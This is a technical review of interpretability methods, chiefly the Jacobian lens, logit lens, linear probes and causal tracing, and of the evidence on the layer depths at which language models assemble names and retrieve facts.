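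Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, turn this into a formula. For a direction $v$ of unit length, the strength with which the averaged matrix responds is

$$\lVert J_l v \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

where $a$ is the average size of the effect on the final state, $\rho_\tau$ measures how consistent the effect is across later token positions, and $\rho_c$ how consistent it is across contexts. Both consistencies run from 0 to 1. In the example, direction A has $a = 2$ but $\rho_c = 0$, while B has 1 for both.

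The formula suggests that, in factual recall, the lens is worse at finding a direction that promotes "Paris" only when the prompt asks for a capital than one that promotes it in nearly any context. A model may use its representation of France to produce "Paris", "French" or "euro", depending on the question. Each of these effects is strong in a few contexts and absent from the rest, so averaging weakens it.

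Two other features of the definition affect how to interpret a reading. Because the average includes later positions, a word can rank highly when the model is likely to produce it several tokens later. The lens also multiplies the matrix by the whole state, even though derivatives describe only small changes. For example, if the final value were the square of the intermediate one, the derivative at 3 would be 6, so the lens would return 18 instead of the correct 9. Ostrow and colleagues add that an average of Jacobians may not resemble any of the individual Jacobians.

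The Jacobian lens therefore predicts the output poorly. Gurnee and colleagues report that its KL divergence from Sonnet 4.5's final distribution is higher than even the logit lens's through most of the network. They see this as an advantage because they want to find concepts that the model uses to reach its answer. On six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept, such as "Mars" in the example above, their lens recovered the concept more often than either of the other lenses. Its margin over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions.

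Even though a Jacobian lens isn't trained on the model's output, it may still supply the answer itself. Its averaged matrix replaces the later layers, so it can contain some of their computation. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues, who averaged Jacobians over prompts about a single relation and obtained a matrix that maps a subject to the right attribute. For example, the matrix for "plays the instrument" maps Miles Davis to "trumpet". A Jacobian lens could in principle retrieve facts in the same way, although averaging over mixed text should remove most operations specific to one relation.

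They reply with interventions. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", they swapped the lens's direction for "spider" with its direction for "ant", and Sonnet 4.5's answer changed from 8 to 6. Over a set of two-step factual prompts, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer. If the swap to "ant" worked only because its direction already contained some of the direction for "6", both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The model therefore seems to use the animal before it has the number, and the lens is picking up at least some real intermediate steps.

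### A readable band from 38% to 92% of depth

Gurnee and colleagues divide the network into three bands. In roughly the first third, the lens mostly returns noise. In the middle band, from about L38 to L92, it returns recognisable concepts, many of which are neither in the prompt nor words the model is about to produce. In the last few layers, it returns the next token.

The study samples 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbers them from 0 to 100, so L38 means a relative depth of 0.38, not layer 38. Neighbouring samples are about 4 points apart, so the change at the lower boundary could lie anywhere between L33 and L38.

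How well the three lenses agree varies with depth:

| Relative depth in Sonnet 4.5 | Comparison of the lenses |
|---|---|
| 0–0.33 | No two lenses agree, and none gives a meaningful reading |
| 0.38–0.58 | The Jacobian lens recovers concepts that the logit lens mostly misses |
| 0.62–0.92 | The logit lens finds many of the same concepts, while the tuned lens mostly gives the eventual output |
| After 0.92 | All three converge on the next token |

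Concepts of any kind begin to be readable at the start of the band, at a relative depth of 0.38, but the answer to the prompt may become readable much later. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate value 21 ranked first at a depth of around 0.71, 42 followed about 8 percentage points later, and the answer, 49, ranked first only in the final layers. The proposed feature engineering stage would fit the first part of the band.

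An independent fit suggests that the lower boundary may not be specific to Claude. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, used the original fitting code on Qwen3.6 27B, with 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. They put the start of its band at layer 24 of 64, a relative depth of 0.38. The two models agree, but neither study compares a series of models with different layer counts. Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know how the band changes with model size.

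Wang and Reid also tested the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". At the start of Qwen's band, 39 layers before the end, the lens's top token matched the model's final top token only 2% of the time. Yet "Italy", which the prompt never mentions, was still recoverable. A reading can therefore be useful even when its overall match with the output is low.

### Silence in the early layers

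Gurnee and colleagues warn that the noise in the first third may mean either that the early layers hold no content the model could put into words or that the lens fails to detect it. The matrix's errors are likely to be largest there, because it stands in for the most layers.

The paper includes one experiment that locates the boundary without the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", the experiment replaced the embedding of a country's name with a blend of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the state at that position shifted gradually from one country to the other with the proportions. From about L38, it stayed close to one of the two and switched abruptly at a threshold. This is good evidence that something changes at that depth. But the change is in which country the name stands for, measured at the name's own position, so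 it does not show where an answer about the country becomes decodable.

Wang and Reid's work on looped models shows that a lens can miss content that is present. Ouro-2.6B runs the same 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192. A Jacobian lens aimed at the final state returned only punctuation throughout the first three loops. When they aimed a separate lens at the end of each loop, they found meaningful content from the second loop onwards. The first lens would have put the onset at a relative depth of 0.75 or later, although the content was already present somewhere between 0.25 and 0.5.

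Ouro is unusual because its training makes the state at the end of every loop decodable by the output layer. Wang and Reid argue that the next loop then re-encodes that state in a way that a single matrix cannot capture. Ordinary models have no such loop boundaries, but the test still shows that a lens can return nothing from layers that demonstrably hold content. It also suggests aiming the lens at a nearer layer as a remedy in ordinary models.

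The *R-lens* keeps the final target but computes the derivatives differently. During the backward pass, it treats the divisor in each normalisation as a constant and simplifies the nonlinear parts of the MLPs, so that errors build up less from layer to layer. In all but the smallest models tested so far, it recovers intermediate concepts more often than the Jacobian lens, especially in the early layers. In one model, given the prompt "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it finds "basketball" at layer 4, while the Jacobian lens doesn't find it until layer 20.

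That reading comes from the position of "Jordan", before the model has processed "plays the sport of", so it cannot be an answer to the question. It fits Geva and colleagues' account of the subject position. The R-lens result therefore weakens the claim that early layers hold nothing readable, but it doesn't show that the answer is present any earlier at the answer position.

### The Eiffel Tower in Qwen and Gemma

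A prompt about the Eiffel Tower allows a direct comparison of the Jacobian and logit lenses in open models. *JLence*, a personal code repository, reimplements the Jacobian lens for two Qwen2.5 and two Gemma 2 models. The prompt asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located and ends with "is the city of". The repository reports the rank of "Paris" at each layer, counting from 0, so that 0 is first place:

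| Model | Layers | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | Rank 2–4 in layers 7–13 | Noise until about layer 22 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | Rank 11–61 in layers 8–10 | Noise until about layer 22 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | Rank about 89 in layers 7–8 | Noise until about layer 18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | Rank 0 by layer 25 | Rank 0 at layer 31 |

In Gemma 2 9B, "Paris" reaches the top rank at a relative depth of about 0.60 with the Jacobian lens and 0.74 with the logit lens, a difference of six layers. "France" ranks just below "Paris" from layer 25 to 40.

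The Jacobian lens leads by much more, 12 to 26 layers depending on the model, if "Paris" only has to be among the top 100 tokens. The lead of 26 must belong to Gemma 2 9B, since the logit lens succeeds by about layer 22 in the other three models. For Gemma on this one prompt, the lead is therefore 14 percentage points of depth with a top-1 criterion and 62 with a top-100 criterion. The 26-layer lead also implies that "Paris" enters the Jacobian lens's top 100 by layer 5, at a relative depth of 0.12.

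An onset at 0.12 would be well before the band that Gurnee and colleagues describe. One explanation is that the top 100 is too loose a criterion. *JLence* found "Rome", "Venice" and "Italy" among the readings in the middle layers, so a high rank for "Paris" may only mean that the model is predicting a well-known European city.

A more serious flaw is that the prompt can be answered without the two steps it is supposed to need, from the tower to France and from France to its capital. The Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so associating the two gives the right answer without France. The Leaning Tower of Pisa would be a better choice, because the association leads to "Pisa" and the two steps lead to "Rome". The example also uses a single prompt and a small averaging corpus, which *JLence* notes leaves the shallow layers noisy, so it cannot establish a depth for Gemma or Qwen.

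### Smaller models

*JLence* also measured how often each lens's top token matches the model's final one. At layer 19 of Qwen2.5 7B, the Jacobian lens matched in about 11% of cases and the logit lens in 3%. In the middle layers of the 1.5B model, the logit lens did as well or better.

The Jacobian lens loses its advantage in GPT-2 small and medium, where the logit lens ranks the model's own next token higher at almost every layer. This alone would matter little, since the Jacobian lens also predicts the output poorly in Sonnet 4.5. But it also does worse on the following five tokens, which is more serious because averaging over later positions should have made it good at predicting them. Too little data is an unlikely cause, because in Sonnet 4.5 the Jacobian lens outperformed both other lenses with as few as ten passages.

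The GPT-2 tests did not cover intermediate concepts or recalled facts, so they do not contradict the results for Claude. But they do rule out a simple comparison across model sizes. If the Jacobian lens works better in large models, answers could appear to become decodable earlier as size increases, even if the models themselves did not differ. The logit lens may bias the comparison in the opposite direction in some families, since it works unusually well in GPT-2.

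### Whether recall depends on the readable band

Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the part of a state that a few of the lens's directions can reconstruct. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the model's activations. They list one-step factual recall among the tasks that do not require it.

To test this, they found the ten most active lens directions at every token position, removed them across a range of layers, and measured how much performance fell on 14 tasks. When they used the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step factual questions fell to nearly zero, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and specialist knowledge, hardly changed. This suggests that the model can retrieve a simple fact without the content that the lens displays.

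But removing the J-space brought the model's score on TriviaQA, another test of factual knowledge, well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. TriviaQA requires the model to produce the answer itself, whereas MMLU includes the right answer among the options. Together, the two results support a narrower conclusion, that the model can still *recognise* facts without the J-space.

The researchers also spared any token in the top ten of the model's normal output, to avoid deleting the words it was about to produce. For "The capital of France is", this would have spared "Paris" at the answer position. The experiment therefore tests whether recall needs *other* readable concepts, but not whether it needs a readable form of the answer.

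Swapping lens directions gives a different result from deleting them. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China", the model's answers about the capital, language and continent all changed to those for China. Across 192 such swaps with countries, months, animals and numbers, the intended answer ranked first in 76, and country swaps worked best. Changes to the J-space can therefore affect one-step recall even if recall does not require the J-space. The model may normally use several copies of the subject, so that deleting one does little harm but replacing it with a different subject changes the answer.

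Experiments on open models have not yet confirmed the division between tasks that need the J-space and tasks that do not. *JLence* obtained the swap from France to China in Qwen and Gemma, but in Gemma 2 9B the same edit also changed the capital of Germany to Beijing, so it was not specific to France. Deleting the J-space in the same model reduced multi-step reasoning by 36%, compared with 32% for deleting a random set of directions of equal size. The repository used a cruder deletion method and much smaller models than Claude, and either could explain why its results differ from Claude's.

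If simple recall does happen mostly outside the J-space, a Jacobian lens is a poor way to determine the layer at which it occurs. The fact could be present in the other nine-tenths of the state's variance for many layers before it appears along any lens direction, and a readout trained to find that particular fact might detect it in those earlier layers.

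## Trained probes: answers present before the model can state them

A probe does not need the model's output layer, so it can detect facts that every lens misses. It can also mislead, because a classifier trained to give the answer may compute it rather than detect it in the model's activations.

### Training one probe per layer

*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) gives the usual form of a linear probe. For the state $h_t^{(l)}$ at token position $t$ and layer $l$,

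$$P(h_t^{(l)}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_P\, h_t^{(l)} + b_P)$$

where $W_P$ has one row for each possible label. To pick a capital from 50 cities, the probe needs 50 rows. Researchers run the model on many prompts without changing its weights, save the states, and adjust $W_P$ and $b_P$ until the right labels become probable. They then score the probe on examples they kept out of training, and start again with a new probe at the next layer. A linear probe can only take weighted sums of the state's coordinates, which limits how much computing it can do itself.

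*The Kinetics of Reasoning* trains an answer probe at the last token of the question and a separate fact probe at the token that names the entity. The fact probe tests whether the model has retrieved a value for that entity.

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to predict the locations of places and the dates of events from the hidden states of Llama 2 and Pythia models. Accuracy rose through the early layers and levelled off around the middle layers. The probes predicted numbers, such as latitude, so the result did not depend on the model having chosen a word.

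Such a curve has a plateau as well as an onset and a peak. The plateau can start, for example, at the first layer to reach 90% of the peak accuracy. Layers after that do not make the label much easier to recover, whereas the peak only identifies the best layer to probe. In the invented 12-layer curve used earlier to compare thresholds, the plateau starts at layer 10.

Probe accuracy can also fall in later layers. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) covers 42 combinations of model and task, all of which required the model to find an answer in the prompt. Probe accuracy peaked before the output layer in all 42, and between one-third and two-thirds of depth in 35. The pattern may be different for facts stored in the model.

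### What a probe has to beat

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. Chelombitko and colleagues did this for their ten cultures, and the shuffled probes reached 12–15% accuracy at their best layers, close to the 10% expected from guessing. This rules out a probe that merely fits noise, but not one that relies on superficial clues, because shuffling also breaks the link between those clues and the labels.

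Testing on entities absent from a probe's training set guards against memorisation. Suppose a probe must predict a country's capital from the hidden state at "France". If France also appeared in the training set, even in a differently worded prompt, the probe could learn to associate similar vectors with Paris. It would then succeed even on the input embedding, before any layer had run.

A third control predicts the label from the question's text alone, since a Japanese-looking name, for example, is a strong clue to a person's citizenship. Rana built this baseline from sequences of two to four characters in the question. It identified the model's answer in 11–18% of cases, compared with 6–8% for shuffled answers.

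Choosing the best of many layers also inflates the reported accuracy unless the choice uses separate data, so *Inside-Out* (2025) picks its layer on a development set. However, its probe classifies an answer already in the input as correct or incorrect. A hidden state may support that judgement at a layer where the answer could not be decoded from the question alone, so the best depth for a truth probe is not a measure of the depth at which the answer first becomes decodable.

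### Names of gods in 18 models

The mythology study by Chelombitko and colleagues covers the most families, with models ranging from 1.2 billion to about 35 billion parameters. Two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For every layer, the researchers averaged the states over the tokens of a figure's name and trained a linear classifier to choose among the ten cultures. Each fifth of the 270 entries served once as the test set, with the classifier trained on the other four-fifths.

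Dividing each model's peak layer by its layer count gives these depths:

| Family | Models | Best probe accuracy | Relative depth of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 4 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.10–0.15 |
| Qwen3.6 | 2 | 0.83–0.88 | 0.17–0.18 |
| Llama 3 | 3 | 0.79–0.88 | 0.25–0.38 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Phi-4 | 2 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.32 and 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 | 3 | 0.77–0.83 | 0.58–0.62 |
| Tiny Aya | 1 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
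| Qwen2.5 | 2 | 0.75–0.80 | 0.89–0.96 |

Relative peak depths agree surprisingly well within families, given how fragile a measure the peak is. The three Yi models have 32, 48 and 60 layers, and their probes peak at layers 20, 28 and 37. A line fitted to those points has a slope of 0.60 and an intercept near zero, as expected if the peak falls at a constant fraction of depth. The mixture-of-experts models peak at about the same depth as their dense relatives. But two generations of Qwen are at nearly opposite ends of the table, so a depth measured in one generation would be a poor guide to the next.

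The logit-lens onsets, defined by a 5% criterion, vary much less across models than the probe peaks, ranging from 0.88 to 0.97 of depth. The onset therefore comes at least 0.73 of the network's depth after the probe's peak in all the Gemma models, but only slightly after it in Qwen2.5 7B.

Much of that gap comes from the choice of label. Telling 270 entries apart takes about 8.1 bits of information, compared with 3.3 for ten cultures. The lens test is even harder, because the right token must rank above every other token in the vocabulary.

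The probe also had less information than Chelombitko and colleagues suggest, so it tests only whether the model associates a name with a culture. They say that it must derive the culture from the name and the role, but the name opens the sentence, and a decoder-only model cannot pass information from the role back to the name. "Apollo" appears as both the Greek and the Roman sun god, with identical prompts, so no probe could get both right.

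Names also recur within cultures, with Loki filling three of the Norse roles and Väinämöinen three of the Finnish ones. Chelombitko and colleagues describe the five parts as balanced by culture but don't mention grouping by name, so the same vector could appear in both training and test data. The repetition would also help the spelling baseline of 0.60, so the margin over that baseline is more trustworthy than the accuracy itself. All the models except the smallest Gemma beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin.

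A more basic problem for any claim about depth is that the probes already scored 0.48 to 0.57 on the input embeddings, more than halfway from chance to the peak in all 18 models. Rana's halfway rule would therefore put the onset of culture at a relative depth of 0 in every model. The models in the table differ in where the last part of the improvement happens, not in where the information first becomes available.

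The lens also has a low threshold for onset, 5% of the 270 names, or 14, so the onset describes the names that are easiest to read. Most models never reached 25% at any depth. Greek and Roman names became readable first, by about 1.3 layers in a 32-layer model when the name only had to be among the top five candidates.

The onset for Qwen3.6 27B comes from a plain sentence prompt because, in the chat format, the lens returned only "Here" at every recorded depth, apparently including the input embedding. This may be a recording fault, since an embedding that no layer has processed has no obvious reason to decode to "Here". With the plain sentence, the right token ranked first at the last layer for 22 of 135 prompts. This model's onset fits the general pattern, but it should not count as a repetition of the same test.

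### Averages in place of an output layer

*The Shape of Wisdom* comes closer to probing for the answer itself. Rana chose 2,256 facts from the database Wikidata so that the same 62 answers recur: 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports. The questions include which country a person is a citizen of and which country a film is from. He put them to the four Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models whose onset layers were compared earlier, and recorded the state at the answer position after every layer.

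Rana's readout uses the average state for each answer, which he calls its *centroid*, instead of the output layer. He kept the 128 directions in which the states vary most and rescaled them so that a few very large coordinates would not dominate the distances. He then compared each new state only with centroids of the same kind of answer, such as the 24 countries. Readability is the share of states that lie nearest the centroid of the model's own answer.

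This readout is a linear probe in disguise. For a rescaled state $x$ and the rescaled centroid $c_a$ of answer $a$,

$$\lVert x - c_a \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 - 2\, c_a \cdot x + \lVert c_a \rVert^2$$

The term $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is the same for every answer, so the nearest centroid depends only on a weighted sum of the state's coordinates plus a constant for each answer. The weights come from averaging rather than from training to maximise accuracy, so the readout is less able to learn to work out the answer itself.

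In all four models, readability jumps within a single layer, from 28–35% to 67–83%, but the onset ranges from 0.47 to 0.71 of depth, a spread of about a quarter of the network. One layer is 6 percentage points of depth in the smallest model, too little to explain this spread.

Some of the abruptness may come from the readout. When a state is halfway between two centroids, a small shift changes which one is nearest, so gradual movement can produce a sudden jump in the count. Rana also measured how tightly questions cluster around their answer's centroid, relative to the distances between centroids. This measure rose fastest around the onset but kept rising for about ten more layers.

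The centroids capture more than the form of the question. At 90% depth, centroids built from one type of question, such as citizenship, identified the answers to other types of question 76–91% of the time. Centroids built from one wording worked almost as well on reworded questions as the standard centroids did.

Rana's centroids also give an estimate of how often the right answer is present but unstated. Centroids built from the true answers identified the correct answer in 61–75% of cases, while the models answered 48–67% of the plain questions correctly. The difference, 6 to 13 percentage points depending on the model, probably overstates the hidden knowledge, because the centroid method selected from a short list of answers and the models had no such list.

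His analysis of wrong answers is more direct. In the three larger models, 52% to 60% of wrong answers were near misses, meaning that the model chose the right answer when given four options. For a typical near miss, the right answer's centroid was already the nearest or second nearest at the onset layer. For the other errors, the right answer's centroid had a median rank between 4 and 8.

### Probing for the answer's own word

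In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) looked for the answer at the subject position. They tested two Llama 3 models, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 on facts about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. For each relation, such as occupation, they trained a linear map from the subject's state to the unembedding row of the answer's first token. They then ranked every token in the vocabulary by how closely its row matched the map's output. No subject appeared in both the training and the test data.

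At the best layer, the probes ranked the right token first for 58–66% of the facts about people, depending on the model. This test is much harder than choosing among ten cultures, and the probes passed it in three model families.

Ravfogel and colleagues put the best layer at roughly 50–80% of the way through the network, but only 4 of their 25 combinations of model and category peak in that range, while 11 peak at the last layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best layer varies from 25% of the way through for programming languages to the last layer for buildings. All the best layers they list are multiples of four, so they may have probed only every fourth layer.

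A repeat of the test used facts from Wikipedia, limited for each model to those it could recall. Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B all peaked at a relative depth of about 0.75. This is better evidence for a shared depth, although it comes from three models, each tested on its own set of facts.

As with the mythology probes, much of the signal was already present at the input. Ravfogel and colleagues score each answer as one divided by its rank, so first place earns 1 and second place 0.5. For people, the average score was 0.44 on the embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer. A first name often indicates gender, and a surname can suggest a country, so the gain of 0.25 is a better measure of what the layers add than the 0.69.

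When each relation has its own probe, the probe also selects the relevant fact, which the model must otherwise do itself. The state at "Marie Curie" may encode her birthplace, occupation and language together, and the birthplace probe picks out one of them. Ravfogel and colleagues demonstrated this in small one-layer transformers trained on random facts. When the models had enough capacity, a linear map for each relation recovered nearly every answer from the subject's embedding alone, but the model still needed its MLP to select the requested fact. When the embeddings were too small, most errors were other facts about the same subject, and the embedding often still encoded the right answer even though the model failed to select it.

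Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, examined the answer position, where that selection should already have happened. They tested Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with a logit lens, a fitted lens and a trained probe, using 500 questions about entities ranging from famous to obscure. The probe passed a question if it scored the right first token above as many as eight decoys, taken from the answers to other questions of the same type. With eight decoys, random guessing would pass about one time in nine. They also trained a control probe on random labels.

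All three readouts found the right token in a substantial fraction of the cases where the model ranked another token first. This supports the claim that some errors happen after the answer has become decodable. It doesn't show how early the answer becomes decodable, because each score is the best from any layer between 0.4 and 0.9 of the model's depth.

### Whether early success means early knowledge

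Even a probe that passes all three controls may be computing the answer rather than reading it from the model's state. Suppose the state at a person's name encodes only that the person is Polish, and 40% of the Polish people in the data were born in Warsaw. A birthplace probe can learn to answer "Warsaw" for anyone Polish, and it will be right for about 40% of the Polish people who were not in its training data. Shuffling the labels would destroy this pattern, and the name alone may not reveal that the person is Polish, so these two controls may not expose the shortcut.

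A sharper test would be whether the probe separates Polish people born in Warsaw from those born in Kraków. The decoys Ruscio and Thompson used only partly test this, because a decoy for a Polish birthplace might be Lagos, which nationality alone would exclude.

Rana's results suggest such a shortcut before the onset. Early readability was 20–55%, well above the question-text baseline, and did not increase towards the jump. He suggests that the model represents some information about the subject's name before it retrieves the fact.

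The signal before the onset also seems to have little influence on the reply. On questions that the model got wrong, Rana added the right answer's centroid to the state and subtracted the wrong answer's. Before the onset, this corrected at most 1% of the errors. At 90% of depth it corrected 83–97%, while random changes of the same size corrected 2–4%. Even when he enlarged the early changes to 44% of the state's length in Llama 3.2 1B, they did no better than random ones. One explanation he offers is that the answer arrives from elsewhere in the prompt at the onset and overrides what was there before. If so, an early probe at the answer position finds information that the model doesn't use to produce the answer.

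How far the output layer lags behind a good probe is still uncertain. Curth and colleagues' figure of two-thirds of depth for family relations falls within Rana's range of 0.47 to 0.71, which would imply almost no lag, while the 0.96 for mythological names would imply a long one. But a centroid that chooses among 24 countries has an easier task than a lens that ranks more than 100,000 tokens. To measure the lag, one could restrict the lens to the same 24 names and run both readouts on the same prompts, at the same position, with the same threshold.

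## Patching and knockout: where names are assembled and facts retrieved

Activation patching and attention knockout test whether the model uses the information in a state, which a probe does not. They can also target a single token position, unlike deleting a whole layer, so researchers can separate what happens at a landmark's name from what happens at the end of the prompt.

### Three runs of one prompt

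Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of patching called *causal tracing*. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a competent model completes with "Seattle". They run the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the normal prompt, and the researchers save the state at every token and layer.
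2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space" and "Needle". The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt names, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restoration run, they use the same noisy embeddings but put back one saved state, such as the one at "Needle" after layer 15. The remaining layers then run as usual.

The *indirect effect* of that state is the probability it recovers:

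$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.80 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.45 in the restoration run. The indirect effect is 0.35, half of the probability that the noise removed. Repeating the restoration run for every token and layer shows which states can bring the answer back.

Noise can put the model into states that no real text would produce. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) avoids this by swapping the subject. It replaces "Michael Jordan" with "Pelé", which changes the answer from basketball to soccer, and then patches in states from the Jordan run. This isolates what differs between the two prompts. Both answers are sports, so patching in a state that encodes only that the answer is a sport would have no effect.

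### Cutting a connection

Attention knockout tests how information moves between tokens, rather than the state at any one token. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. Geva and colleagues set chosen scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. In the Space Needle prompt, they would stop "downtown" from attending to "Space" and "Needle" at certain layers and leave everything else intact. If "Seattle" then becomes less probable, the prediction depended on information that "downtown" drew from the name at those layers.

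Patching can show that a state is enough to restore an answer, while knockout shows that information must pass between two positions at a given depth.

Information blocked at one layer can get through at the next, so Geva and colleagues block nine neighbouring layers at once in GPT-2 XL, which has 48, and five in GPT-J, which has 28. That is almost a fifth of each network, so the method would not reliably detect a difference of a few layers between two models.

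### Assembling a word from its pieces

Before a model can recall where the Space Needle is, it has to combine "Space" and "Needle" into one name. Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied a simpler version of this task in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They took words that the tokenizer stores as one token, such as "table", and split them into pieces, such as "ta" and "ble". They measured success by the cosine similarity, at the second-to-last layer, between the state at the final piece and the state of the intact word.

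In Llama 2 7B, "po" + "or" reaches a similarity of 0.91 with "poor", while "err" + "or" reaches only 0.48 with "error". The two words end in the same piece, so any difference at "or" must come from the earlier piece through attention. Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run and checked whether the final state came to resemble "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, copying this output at layer 1 closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component at any layer. (They number layers from 0, so their layer 1 is the model's second.)

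They then reversed the design with pairs that share the first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". Copying the same attention output closed 1% of the gap, and copying that layer's MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore carries a signal about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines that signal with the piece already there.

Two checks support this reading. The attention patch closed only 6% of the gap in ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", compared with 51% for split words on the same measure. The patch also changed the model's next prediction, raising agreement with the prediction for the intact word from 3.5% to 27.6%, compared with 60.4% for a successful split.

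Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found signs of the same process in GPT-2 without running the model at all. The input at each position is a token embedding $e$ plus a position embedding $p$. Leaving out normalisation and bias terms, the first layer's attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ splits into four parts:

$$(e_i + p_i)\,W\,(e_j + p_j)^\top = e_i W e_j^\top + p_i W p_j^\top + e_i W p_j^\top + p_i W e_j^\top$$

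The first part depends only on which tokens are involved. For the piece "iens", one head scores "sap" highest, which completes "sapiens". Averaged over many tokens, this head ranks a piece that forms a known pair above one that does not about 88% of the time. The parts that depend on position favour nearby tokens. The first layer's weights therefore already direct attention to tokens that are close and likely to belong together, but this does not establish that the layer finishes combining them.

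### A number of layers or a fraction of depth

Busigin and Pinter found both steps, transfer by attention and composition by the MLP, in all twelve models they tested, which came from eight families. The number of layers involved depended on how a model represents word order. *Rotary* encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares, so their match depends on the distance between tokens. *Learned absolute* encoding adds a trained vector for each position to the embedding. *ALiBi* lowers attention scores in proportion to the distance between tokens.

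They summarise the depth as 1 to 5 layers with rotary encoding and 5 to 10 with learned positions. These are layer numbers counted from 0, so one more layer has run in each case. For words in two pieces, the rotary models in fact stop at layer 3, and the only model outside the learned group to reach 5 is BLOOM, which uses ALiBi. The following table converts their figures into layers completed when patching the state at the last piece closes at least 80% of the gap, with the relative depth in brackets:

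| Model | Position encoding | Layers in the model | Word in two pieces | Word in four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Rotary | 28 | 2 (0.07) | 6 (0.21) |
| Llama 2 7B | Rotary | 32 | 3 (0.09) | 6 (0.19) |
| Gemma 2 2B | Rotary | 26 | 3 (0.12) | 6 (0.23) |
| Pythia 1B | Rotary | 16 | 4 (0.25) | 7 (0.44) |
| Pythia 410M | Rotary | 24 | 4 (0.17) | 7 (0.29) |
| Pythia 6.9B | Rotary | 32 | 4 (0.13) | 7 (0.22) |
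| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 6 (0.20) | 18 (0.60) |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned | 24 | 6 (0.25) | 12 (0.50) |
| OPT 1.3B | Learned | 24 | 8 (0.33) | 12 (0.50) |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned | 32 | 11 (0.34) | 15 (0.47) |
| GPT-2 Large | Learned | 36 | 8 (0.22) | 16 (0.44) |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 8 (0.17) | 18 (0.38) |

The result is clearest in Pythia, whose models have 16, 24 and 32 layers. All three need four layers to assemble a two-piece word and seven for a four-piece word, so assembly takes a fixed number of layers from the input, and its relative depth halves between the shallowest model and the deepest. GPT-2 comes close to this pattern. For four-piece words, the larger model needs two more layers than the smaller one, whereas a constant fraction of depth would require about five more. In OPT, the fraction is nearly constant at both word lengths. Neither the number of layers nor the relative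 depth is consistent across families, since two-piece words take from 2 to 11 layers, and from 0.07 to 0.34 of depth.

An early stage that takes a fixed number of layers can also shift the relative depth of later events. If a model assembles the name in its first four layers and reaches the answer halfway through the rest, the answer arrives at layer 10 in a 16-layer model, a relative depth of 0.63, and at layer 18 in a 32-layer model, a relative depth of 0.56. The answer would seem to come earlier in the deeper model, even though both models follow the same rule.

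Position encoding best separates the rotary models from those with learned encodings among the features Busigin and Pinter compared, which include width, training data and tokenizer. But no experiment changed the encoding alone. GPT-Neo and GPT-J come closest to that comparison because they share training data and a tokenizer. GPT-Neo needs six layers and GPT-J needs two, but GPT-J is also more than four times as large.

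Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with rotary encoding can pick out the previous token in one step, while a model with learned positions must first work out which token is adjacent. They have not tested this, and Kamoda and colleagues give some reason to doubt it, since GPT-2's first layer already favours nearby tokens. GPT-2 may find the right token immediately but still need several layers to combine it with the others.

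The method also excludes every name that has no single-token form, including nearly all the full names in factual questions. Because a model always encounters "Pietro Mennea" in pieces during training, but rarely "table", it could well assemble the real name in fewer layers than a word artificially split into as many pieces.

### From an enriched subject to an extracted answer

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts through GPT-2 XL. Adding noise to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the hidden state at the last subject token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points, the most for any layer at that position. When they restored components separately, MLP outputs at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. The other important region was the answer position in the last layers,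 where attention mattered more.

Based on this map, they proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve properties of the subject and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any given fact.

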